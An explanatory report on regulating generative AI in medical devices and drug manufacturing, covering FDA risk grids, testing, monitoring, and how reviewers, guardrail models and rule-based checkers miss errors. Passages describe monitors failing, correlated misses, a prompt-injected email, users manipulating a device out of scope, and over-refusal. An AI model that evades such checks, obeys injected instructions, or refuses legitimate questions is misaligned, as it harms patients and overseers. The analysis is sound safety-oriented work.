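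The draft Annex 22 gives a different reason, which is that a model might not give the same answer to the same input. The FDA's reason is better because it identifies what makes test results hard to extend to new cases. A chatbot that accepts any medical question would be just as hard to sample if it always answered the same question identically. But a model that sorts reports into three risk classes has few possible outputs and fairly predictable inputs, so the older methods may still suit it even if its answers occasionally vary.

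Formal policy may be a long way off. Covington points out that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI-enabled devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. The FDA does not appear to have finalised its January 2025 draft on the lifecycle of these devices, and the published text is still marked "Not for Implementation".

### A grid of independence and consequence

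The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid with two axes. The first is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four positions along it:

- Non-directive information, such as a risk score for heart disease.
- Information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
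- Action under a clinician's supervision.
- Fully autonomous action.

The second axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, which ranges from limited to severe. Two equally autonomous functions can differ on this axis. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because clot-dissolving drugs can cause dangerous bleeding.

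A manufacturer could not lower a device's position on the grid just by changing its label. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), adding "talk to your doctor" does not make a directive output less directive in the FDA's view. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advice about adjusting an insulin dose ranks high, even though a chatbot giving either is only providing information. Because a conversation can move from general information into instructions, the FDA would assess realistic conversations as a whole.

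The FDA may also rank functions for patients as higher risk, since patients often cannot recognise a wrong answer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) opposes doing this automatically. The Chamber would consider how urgent the decision is and whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. By these criteria, a list of points to raise at the next appointment is less risky than an instruction to change a dose tonight, even if patients receive both directly. This refinement is sensible, and the FDA's concern still applies to the dose instruction, which a patient may follow without anyone checking it.

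The Chamber supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing devices on them. It also warns that sharp boundaries could lead manufacturers to design around the categories instead of the risk. Covington adds that the FDA has not explained how the grid relates to its three existing device classes, or what evidence it would expect for each part of the grid.

In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a specialist in device regulation compares the grid with ISO 14971, treating independence as a counterpart to the probability of harm. The match is loose. In the earlier estimate of yearly harms, independence mainly affects how many errors get past a person, and consequence affects how much damage those errors do. Neither axis covers the model's error rate or how often people use it. A chatbot with ten million users and mostly minor errors could cause more total harm than a stroke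 system used for a thousand patients.

### An examination followed by supervised practice

The FDA models its proposed testing of these devices on how doctors are trained and licensed. Medical schools and licensing boards don't test a doctor on every case she might see, so they combine examinations with supervised practice. A device manufacturer would likewise run standard tests, which the FDA calls benchmarking, and then confirm the results in more realistic settings. It would test the finished device as people will use it, not just the underlying language model.

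Innolitics lists ten elements of benchmarking, in four groups. A manufacturer would use the ones that fit its device.

- Safety covers recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use when a user tries to manipulate the device, and admitting uncertainty.
- Clinical proficiency covers medical knowledge, asking the right follow-up questions, calculations such as doses by body weight, and clear communication.
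- Generalisability covers consistent performance across repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations, and across groups of patients, including people with different dialects and levels of literacy.
- Agentic competence covers devices that plan and carry out several steps. They have to recognise when a tool returns an error, and stop for human approval before an irreversible action.

Under this scheme, testing would measure variation between runs and sensitivity to rewording. The FDA would also look for excessive caution. A chatbot that sends every caller to the emergency department never misses an emergency, but the FDA would count the needless referrals as harm. The agency would also treat the refusal of legitimate questions as a failure.

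In an FDA meeting summary, Dr Badano, whose team at the agency studies evaluation methods, says that benchmarks with standard datasets allow large comparisons but may encourage developers to tune a model to one kind of data. Expert evaluation adapts better to clinical needs but takes more resources and is subjective. The FDA also acknowledges that public test sets may have been in a model's training data.

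For the second stage, clinical confirmation, the FDA describes five methods, which become more rigorous and expose patients to more risk:

1. Testers run the device on records of past patients.
2. A hospital runs the device on current patients but hides its outputs from the people treating them, which engineers call shadow deployment.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
4. Clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
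5. Researchers follow patients in a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial.

A manufacturer would not always need the fifth. For answers that have no single correct version, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice". The panel sets a higher standard than a typical doctor working alone, because it can correct one member's mistake. Either comparison would give device manufacturers the human baseline that most medicines factories lack.

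The FDA expects the people who grade the answers to be independent of the device's manufacturer and the model's developer. It says this expectation "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Innolitics reads this as permission to use LLMs as graders, and suggests that experts annotate 1,000 reports to train a grader instead of annotating 10,000 themselves. Experts would still have to check a sample of the answers the grader accepted, so the grader saves less work when the device's errors must be very rare.

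Lenz finds little new in the two stages, which she says "essentially describe verification and validation" under other names. She is more concerned that the FDA does not explain how manufacturers should derive acceptance criteria for devices with varied outputs, and she would settle this before discussing how to test such devices. Her criticism is fair, because manufacturers cannot work out from a list of ten things to test how many wrong answers they may tolerate in each.

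The comparison with doctors is also limited because a language model's knowledge can be much less even than a person's. Examiners can test a doctor on a few topics because people who understand those topics usually understand closely related ones. But Kim and colleagues found that a model's failures on one maths problem occurred mostly at a single fraction. Similarly, the Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it suggests general, human-like ability. It wants manufacturers to test specific tasks and report where the device is and is not reliable. The FDA's plan to choose tests by intended use would already partly meet this request.

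### Two devices on the grid

The entries below cover a chatbot that advises patients on minor skin complaints and a system that starts clot-dissolving treatment for stroke patients without waiting for a doctor. They are only what the FDA's general principles suggest, since the agency has not specified the evidence for each position.

| | Skin chatbot | Stroke system |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Gives information | Acts autonomously |
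| Consequence of an error | Usually limited | Severe |
| Main benchmarks | Recognising dangerous rashes, staying within scope, handling reworded questions | Finding reasons not to treat, calculating doses, detecting faulty data, stopping for approval |
| Clinical confirmation | Past patients' questions and actors | Shadow deployment, then a prospective study |
| Monitoring | Periodic retesting and a sample of conversations | Close review of each treated patient |

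Suppose the chatbot must miss fewer than one in 100 rashes that need urgent care. By the earlier formula, the manufacturer needs 299 such cases without a miss, which it could collect from past records. If the stroke system must wrongly treat fewer than one in 1,000 patients for whom the drug is unsafe, the test requires 2,995 of those patients without an error. A group of hospitals that sees 1,000 such patients a year would need three years of shadow deployment.

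The chatbot's low ranking depends on it handling only minor complaints. If a user mentions a fever and a stiff neck along with the rash, a reassuring answer could be fatal. Unless the manufacturer shows that the chatbot recognises such cases and sends the patient for help, the FDA would have good reason to rank it higher.

The stroke system's manufacturer could reduce its burden by requiring a doctor to approve each treatment, but it would then need evidence that doctors notice wrong treatments. It could also keep the language model from making the decision. Innolitics cites a device from the company UpDoc, cleared by the FDA in December 2025, in which a language model holds the conversation and a fixed protocol governs the medical decisions. However, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. MedTech Dive may not count devices whose medical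 decisions come from conventional software, or UpDoc's device may have been cleared but not yet on sale.

### Models from other companies, and agents

Many device makers will build on another company's language model and cannot inspect its training data or planned updates. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that such a model can affect safety-critical features of the device, including what it refuses to answer and how it formats its output.

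The FDA suggests letting the model's developer send information to the agency in a voluntary, confidential master file. A device maker could then refer to the file in its application, with the developer's permission. The file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the developer's commitments to give notice of updates. Submitting the file would not authorise the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to prove that the finished device works.

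Master files could help the FDA judge whether a device maker has tested for the right failures. They would help the device maker less if it could cite a file but not read it. The FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks developers might provide the information to attract customers who need FDA clearance. That is plausible for a developer that wants medical business, but a large developer may not think these customers are worth the trouble.

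The FDA asks whether agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of steps or use other software, need additional tests and oversight, but it has not proposed a separate framework for them. Testing each step separately could be misleading, because small chances of error add up across steps and an agent may recover from some mistakes. The manufacturer therefore needs to test complete tasks.

### Less evidence before approval in return for monitoring

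The FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely after approval. Monitoring could include rerunning the benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift. Updates could follow a predetermined change control plan.

Innolitics has lobbied for this exchange since the November 2024 meeting. The consultancy helps companies prepare FDA applications, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. It argues that a study before approval tests one version of the model on one group of patients, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Monitoring covers the patients who actually use the device, and it can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics believes the exchange would give the FDA more evidence.

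It could well be right about the quantity for a widely used device. If doctors use a device 100,000 times a year and reviewers read a random 1 percent of its outputs, the reviewers see 1,000 real cases a year, more than three times the 299 in the chatbot example.

Patients bear the risk of this delay in gathering evidence. If the manufacturer tests 299 cases before approval instead of 2,995 and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. At 100,000 uses a year, that means up to 1,000 serious errors instead of 100.

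If reviewers read 1 percent of outputs, on average 100 serious errors will have occurred by the time they see one, whatever the error rate. Finding the first would take about five weeks if 1 percent of outputs were seriously wrong and about a year if 0.1 percent were, but in both cases about 100 patients would have received a seriously wrong output. Reading 10 percent of outputs would reduce the average to ten errors but require ten times as much reviewing. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they read.

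If a hundred patients use hydrocortisone on the wrong harmless rash, most will recover anyway, but wrongly giving a hundred patients a drug that can cause bleeding in the brain would be unacceptable. The exchange is therefore hardest to justify for devices like the stroke system, where it would save manufacturers the most money. It is easiest to defend for devices whose errors have limited consequences, but those already need less evidence before approval.

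Shadow deployment can provide some of the same evidence without the danger. The device processes real data from current patients, but no one acts on its outputs. The manufacturer still has to pay for this before it has any sales, and cannot learn how doctors respond to outputs they never see. The Chamber asked the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would be reliable enough to support an application.

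The FDA's past practice gives some reason to doubt that it will accept the exchange. According to Lenz, earlier guidance already allowed data from after approval to fill some gaps in the evidence, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that, after the 2024 meeting, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency's approval routes updated. If the FDA accepted weaker evidence before approval without the power to enforce monitoring, it would be relying on manufacturers' promises to monitor their devices.

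Comments on the discussion paper closed on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500, with widely differing advice. The American Hospital Association also commented, and 24x7 reports that it had earlier suggested that detailed monitoring plans could speed up clearance. According to MedTech Dive, AdvaMed responded to an earlier FDA request about monitoring by opposing uniform requirements and preferring existing quality systems. It objected to uniform or duplicate rules but not to monitoring itself. But if the FDA required less evidence before approval and let each manufacturer decide how much to monitor, it could have less evidence both before and after approval.

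Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. The groups argue that these companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. To monitor the devices after approval, however, the companies would depend on hospitals, which hold the records of what happened to patients.

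## Whether human reviewers and automatic checks catch the errors

Companies that want to use an imperfect model usually plan to add checks to catch its mistakes. The FDA would ask for less evidence about a model if a qualified person checks its output, and the industry's proposals add guardrails. But in several experiments from 2025 and 2026, people who checked AI output missed between a third and two-thirds of the errors. Automatic checks vary even more in reliability, from small programs that reliably test for one thing to models that miss almost every error.

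### How many wrong outputs people catch

Researchers in aviation first described automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of the effect from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The AI product was simulated, so these figures may not carry over to a real tool.

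The experiment most like the deviation tool's review step is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending. Four drafts contained errors. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one of the 20 corrected all four. Epocrates reports that 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Nine in ten participants considered the drafts trustworthy.

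If reviewers at the example site did no better, about 133 of the 200 seriously wrong summaries a year would get past them, rather than the ten assumed in the optimistic version of the earlier estimate. With the other figures unchanged, the expected number of harms would be about 13 a year instead of one.

Reviewers seem to do better when they form their own opinion first. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw the answer of a language model that looks up medical sources and cites them. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. In 48 of those decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (64.6 percent).

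In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether a measurement on a tissue sample was above or below 25 percent, then saw AI advice and could change their minds. Across 560 assessments, experts corrected a wrong judgment after correct advice 29 times and abandoned a right one after wrong advice 38 times. Time pressure did not make these harmful reversals more frequent, though it appeared to make the resulting estimates worse. The 38 reversals are about 7 percent of all assessments, but that total includes cases in which the advice was right, so experts accepted more than 7 percent of the wrong advice that could have misled them.

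A reviewer must read the deviation record to form her own opinion before seeing the AI-generated summary, but the tool saves time mainly by letting her skip the record.

Physicians trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for those who received error-free advice. Only about 70 percent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*,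 so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. However, the comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap comes from the help that correct advice gave them.

Review works much better when the reviewer already knows what the text should say. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. A clinician who took part in the conversation can compare the note with her memory of it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify independently. The quality reviewer at the example site was probably not in the room when the filter failed, so the output is harder for her to verify.

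These experiments also contained far more errors than a useful tool would make. Errors affected 22 percent of the drafts in the patient-message simulation and half of the cases in the Pakistani trial, compared with 2 percent of summaries in the example. The site's whole quality team would encounter a serious error about once every two days. People who rarely find anything wrong may well look less carefully, and if so, the experiments overstate how much reviewers catch. On the other hand, participants in a simulation may be less careful than reviewers at work because they know that their mistakes won't harm a patient.

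When errors are rare, most of a reviewer's objections will also be mistaken. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44 percent of the planted errors (55 percent of the largest and 29 percent of the smallest) and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. At those rates, the site's reviewers would raise 88 justified objections a year and 980 unjustified ones. Reviewers who are wrong in eleven out of twelve objections may reasonably start to raise fewer of them.

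### Errors that the output does not reveal

Attentive reviewers can miss errors when the output looks plausible. In Bhandari's packaging site case, each proposal seemed reasonable on its own, and the error became visible only across months of results, so asking reviewers to concentrate harder would probably have achieved little. Bhandari reports in Pharmaceutical Online that the client tightened change control, and using the tool at a site it was not trained on now requires a formal change and an assessment beforehand.

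Omissions are also hard for reviewers to catch, because noticing one requires knowing what should be there. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 comments from ten physicians on AI summaries of patients' charts. When the physicians found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information. Omissions were probably more common than the comments suggest, since the physicians could report only the ones they noticed.

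Invented information can be just as inconspicuous. One chart summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when it was moderate. The sentence reads equally well with either word, so a reader can find the error only by checking the chart. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from AI-generated clinical notes. They found a 1.47 percent rate of invented content and a 3.45 percent rate of omissions, and judged 44 percent of the inventions serious enough to affect a patient's care. If those rates applied to a half-page deviation summary of ten sentences, and errors fell at random, about 6 percent of summaries would contain a serious invention. That is three times the error rate assumed in the example, even without counting omissions.

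AI output sometimes omits a legal requirement. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter of 2 April to a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The company told inspectors that it had used AI agents to create its product specifications, procedures and master production records to comply with FDA rules. The agency found that the company had failed to review these documents for accuracy and compliance, and cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving them. The company had also distributed products without validating its process, and when inspectors pointed this out, it replied that the AI agent had never mentioned the requirement.

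The inspectors also saw insects and filth in the factory, and the company had released products without microbiological tests, so AI was one problem among many. Hardly any review took place, so the case provides little evidence about how often a competent reviewer misses errors. It does show that someone who relies on a model to list the requirements has no way of noticing when the list is incomplete.

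If the company resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear every output. The FDA did not specify how thorough the review must be or how many errors the reviewer may miss. According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), earlier warning letters about AI concerned whether an AI system was itself a medical device. This letter therefore extends the agency's attention to how manufacturers use AI.

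### Whether the model's explanation helps the reviewer

Having the model explain its answer may not help a reviewer check the reasoning, because the explanation is also generated text and can be as coherent for a wrong answer as for a right one. Drapeau argues that a plausible explanation may be worse than none if it makes the reviewer more confident than the evidence justifies.

Experiments partly support his view. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

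The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help. Those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation were right 5 points more often, a difference that could be due to chance.

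However, the step-by-step format did not make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting wrong answers. When the diagnosis and the reasoning were both wrong, they followed the model 30.4 percent of the time, compared with 25 to 31 percent when a wrong diagnosis came with little or no explanation. The most misleading format was a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, which was meant to encourage radiologists to consider alternatives. They followed a wrong first choice in 63 to 80 percent of cases.

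Citations are easier to check than explanations because a reviewer can open the source and compare. But a citation that seems to support a wrong answer can be very persuasive. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who saw no support for a wrong answer in the model's citations kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When at least one citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept the right one in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and because the researchers did not assign persuasive citations at random, the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been harder to reject for other reasons.

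For the deviation tool, the most useful explanation is probably a link from each sentence of the summary to its source passage in the record. The reviewer could then check an invented test result in seconds, but the links would not help her find a failed test that the summary left out.

### Guardrails that use a second model

Many guardrails are models that check another model's output, sometimes along with its input, and either pass or block it. Some check for prohibited content, such as instructions for making weapons. The deviation tool would need one that compares each summary with the record and flags omissions, invented details and wrong classifications. Before its workshop, EMA asked how reliably guardrails can do this kind of work.

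Perhaps the closest published measurements come from tests in which researchers insert errors into scientific papers and ask models to review them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted 357 errors into papers on astrophysics and machine learning. When asked for an ordinary review, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 percent of the errors in one of the two fields, ranging from 22 to 80 percent depending on the type of error. The strongest systems found between 57 and 73 percent of the subtle errors. Two open-weight models tuned to review machine learning papers found less than 3 percent.

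Other tests gave lower figures. The best system in *ProReviewer* (2026) found 27 percent of the errors planted in 115 papers, one per paper. It sometimes recorded an error in its working log but left it out of the final review. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models found 12.1 percent of 145 verified errors. Explicitly telling them to verify the paper raised this to 22.2 percent, so a company also has to test the wording of a guardrail's instructions and keep it under change control.

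Checking the deviation tool's summaries would be easier than reviewing papers, because a guardrail could compare each summary with the record line by line. Newer models may also do better. A guardrail could therefore conceivably catch 90 percent of errors, but a company would have to demonstrate that rate on its own records.

False alarms also matter. Suppose the site's guardrail catches 90 percent of the seriously wrong summaries and also flags 5 percent of the sound ones, close to the overall error rate of the best grader Zhang and Martinez tested. Each year it would raise 180 justified alarms and 490 false ones, and staff would have to investigate all 670. If they got used to false alarms and dismissed one in five of the justified ones, 36 errors would get through, more than the 20 the guardrail missed.

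The company also has to decide what happens when the guardrail returns no verdict. In Eslamimehr's (2026) comparison of ten language models in *SAGE*, automated judges produced usable verdicts on only 375 of 794 responses. A factory's guardrail ought to be far more dependable than that, but a server can still fail or time out. If the system treats a missing verdict as approval, every such failure lets a summary through unchecked without anyone noticing. Holding the summary until a person has read the record prevents this, but takes time.

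### Confidence thresholds

A confidence threshold sends uncertain cases to a person instead of using a second model to find the errors. It works only if the model's wrong answers tend to have lower confidence scores than its right ones. Suppose the deviation tool attaches a score to each proposed class, and the company has staff read the full record for the 1,000 lowest-scoring reports each year. If 120 of the 200 errors fall in this group, 80 remain in the other 9,000 reports. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the group will contain about 20 errors, and about 180 will remain. Staff spend 500 extra hours reading in either case.

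The company can tell which case applies by comparing the scores with the correct classes on a set of past reports. Such scores are often informative for vial inspection and other tasks with a few fixed categories. A language model's token probabilities are a weaker guide, because a fluent mistake can have a high probability.

Disagreement between models can substitute for a score. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, averaged from the verdicts of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95 percent confidence interval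 1.4 to 13.9). These physicians were also reminded of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the traffic light.

Agreement between models, or between repeated runs of one model, is less informative than disagreement. A threshold based on agreement would pass the consistently wrong answers that Pinhanez and colleagues found. A green light on such an answer might also make reviewers less careful than they would be with no light.

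The tool in Bhandari's case had a related fault. It gave low scores to reports with unfamiliar vocabulary, when a better design would have marked them "undecided". To do that, the tool would need to check whether the input resembles the training data, and a score for the output may not provide that check.

### Rules outside the model

A rule-based checker is a conventional program that compares the model's proposal with fixed conditions and blocks it if any condition fails. No proposal can bypass the checker. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative model with an external checker as a "proposal mechanism" that a separate decision process has to govern. It rejects relying on prompt instructions, because nothing forces a model to follow them.

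Dai and colleagues distinguish structural constraints, such as capacity limits and the requirement that what goes in must come out, from semantic ones, which concern the attributes of the content. Rules work well for structural constraints. If a draft batch record shows 10,000 vials filled, 9,700 accepted and 200 rejected, a program can detect by arithmetic alone that 100 are missing. Questions about meaning are harder to check with rules unless someone has already recorded the answers as data.

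| Property of the deviation summary | Can a rule check it? |
|---|---|
| It names the same batch as the record | Yes |
| The proposed class is minor, major or critical | Yes |
| A batch with a failed filter test is not classed as minor | Yes, if the laboratory system stores the result as pass or fail |
| Every test result in it also appears in the record | Yes for stored data, only partly for free text |
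| It includes everything relevant | No, only items on a fixed list |
| It gives the true cause of the fault | No |

Within its limits, such a program can be much more reliable than a model, and the company can validate it like the tablet release program. The program should never miss an error in a property it reads from stored data if the rule and the data are correct.

Rules that search free text can miss errors and raise false alarms. A program that looks for the word "failed" will miss "did not meet the limit" and wrongly flag "none of the tests failed". The company has to measure how often the program makes each kind of mistake, just as it would for a model. Even a rule that works as written can let a bad answer through. A program that rejects any insulin dose above 10 units will stop a proposed dose of 100 but accept 8 for a patient who needs 4.

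The model must also be unable to bypass the checker. In Eslamimehr's design, a classifier or other unprivileged component cannot grant itself the authority to act, because the system contains no path from its ordinary states to the authorised ones. In a factory, the language model's account would have no permission to change a batch's status. Only a separate program could do so, and only with a valid approval from the Qualified Person. This protection works regardless of how often the model is wrong or whether a malicious instruction in a pasted email has misled it.

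Permissions limit only what the model can do directly. The Qualified Person can still approve a batch by mistake because of a false summary, and the program will then act on that approval. Rules therefore work best where the model would otherwise act by itself, and less well where it advises a person.

### What happens when the same error escapes every check

Companies often combine several checks and multiply their miss rates. Suppose 2 percent of the model's outputs are seriously wrong, a guardrail catches 90 percent of these errors, and a reviewer catches 80 percent of what remains. The share of outputs with an uncaught error is

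$$0.02 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.0004$$

or one output in 2,500. At the example site, the guardrail would let 20 of the 200 errors through each year and the reviewer would miss four of those.

The multiplication is valid only if the errors that pass the guardrail are no harder for the reviewer to catch than other errors. Suppose she cannot detect half of the errors that the guardrail misses, perhaps because both accept any fluent explanation. She then misses ten of the 20 errors plus a fifth of the other ten, so 12 get through, or about one output in 830. In the worst case, she catches none of the errors that the guardrail misses.

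| Assumption | Uncaught errors a year | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail and reviewer miss errors independently | 4 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Half of the guardrail's misses are invisible to the reviewer | 12 | 1 in 830 |
| The reviewer misses everything the guardrail misses | 20 | 1 in 500 |
| Independent misses, with catch rates of 60.5% and 33.4% | 53 | 1 in 190 |

The last row uses GPT-5.5's detection rate on scientific papers and the physicians' detection rate in the patient-message simulation. Both tasks differ from checking deviation summaries, so the result is only rough, but it suggests that the assumed detection rates of 90 and 80 percent may matter as much as the assumption of independence.

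Eslamimehr gives an exact formula for two checks. If they miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of all errors, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

With miss rates of 10 and 20 percent, the first term is 0.02 and the square root is 0.12. A correlation of one third therefore raises the share of errors that both checks miss from 2 to 6 percent, or from four to 12 uncaught errors a year.

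Testing the guardrail and the reviewer separately will not reveal that they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose the guardrail misses 20 of 200 errors, or 10 percent, and the company gives the reviewer all 200 and she misses 40, or 20 percent. If their misses were independent, about four errors would get past both. But if 12 of the errors she misses are among the guardrail's 20, then 12 will get through, even though both measured rates are accurate.

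Adding more checks helps only up to a point. Eslamimehr also considers a shared cause that can make every check fail at once, and shows that adding checks then cannot guarantee a joint miss rate below the probability of that cause. Suppose 5 percent of errors get past every check. Ten of the site's 200 errors then go uncaught however many checks the company adds. If a guardrail misses 10 percent of the other errors and a reviewer misses 20 percent, about 14 errors in total go uncaught. A third check that catches 90 percent of the errors that can be caught would reduce the total only to a little over ten.

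Using models from different vendors may reduce the number of errors that all the checks miss, but the information each check receives probably matters more. If a summary omits the failed filter test, neither a guardrail nor a reviewer that sees only the summary has evidence of the failure. A program that takes the test result directly from the laboratory system could catch it, as could a second reviewer who reads the original records for a random sample of approved reports.

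The company can measure how often the guardrail and the reviewers miss the same errors by testing them in sequence. It could plant 1,000 errors in past summaries, run the guardrail, and mix the 100 or so that get through with sound summaries for the reviewers to check under normal time pressure. If the reviewers catch about 80, the assumption of independence is reasonable for those errors. If they catch about 40, the rate of uncaught errors is three times the product of the separate miss rates. Waiting for 100 natural errors to pass the guardrail would take about five years at the example site, so planting them is the only practical way to get an early answer. But the company can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, and before the periodic review nobody in Bhandari's case would have thought to plant a packaging fault with a low rating.

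## Whether some uses should stay closed to generative models

Some errors will get past every check because nobody thought to look for them. A medicines factory can usually tolerate such errors because it can hold a batch, recall it, or switch the model off once someone notices the problem. These remedies come too late if the first serious failure kills many people.

The case for exclusion is strongest for functions where a single failure could be catastrophic. Suppose a control system acts 1,000 times a year, and the public will tolerate one catastrophe in 10,000 years. The system must then fail less than once in ten million actions. Showing this would take about 30 million representative test cases without a failure. Reliability engineers found in the 1990s that testing alone can seldom support such a claim. Monitoring doesn't solve the problem either, because it would reveal the true failure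 rate only after a catastrophe.

Risk management can also lead to the conclusion that a use should stay closed to generative models. Makers of medical device software assume that the software will fail and then count only the controls outside it. If no outside control would prevent a catastrophe, the analysis rules out the use, whether or not the model gives the same answer every time. EMA raises this situation when it asks about decisions that no combination of guardrails and oversight can make safe.

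### Cummings's argument about weapons

The best-known case for a ban is *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a 2025 position paper by Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University. She would forbid generative AI "to control, direct, guide or govern any weapon" and rejects it even as an assistive tool. She extends the ban to every safety-critical system, which she defines as any system that can directly or indirectly injure or kill someone.

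Her argument starts from the kinds of reasoning a task requires. Drones already have reliable skills, such as balanced flight, and follow rules, such as staying inside an assigned area. They do badly when no rule fits. In 2023 a Russian jet dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for protecting itself, and time delays kept its remote operators from stepping in.

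Decisions to fire can be even harder. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed an Iraqi plant with a sign in English saying it made baby milk. American officials called the sign a ruse and the plant a biological weapons facility, and people still dispute which it was. Cummings thinks a model prone to inventing facts only adds to the uncertainty of such a decision.

She also argues that human supervision cannot make the idea workable. Operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure become overloaded and prone to automation bias. Remote staff can help a self-driving car that gets stuck, but a weapon's operators may have no time to intervene.

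Cummings would lift the ban if two conditions were met. Researchers must be able to predict when a model is likely to hallucinate and how large the error will be, and developers need a science of testing, with physical ranges for controlled tests of systems in unusual situations. She does not require developers to eliminate hallucinations. For instance, if shadows in tunnels caused a car's cameras to detect objects that weren't there, brighter headlights might be enough.

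She concedes that a ban has a drawback, because these systems mature only through real-world use. Nobody knew how often self-driving cars brake for imaginary objects until they were on the road.

Some of her evidence is out of date, because she relies on GPT-4's failures at planning and mathematics and current models are far better at both. In one study she cites, the hallucination rate was 27.6 percent for news summaries and 68.6 percent for turning data into text, so a rate measured on one task is a poor predictor of the rate on another. She is also wrong that neural networks give different outputs every time they run.

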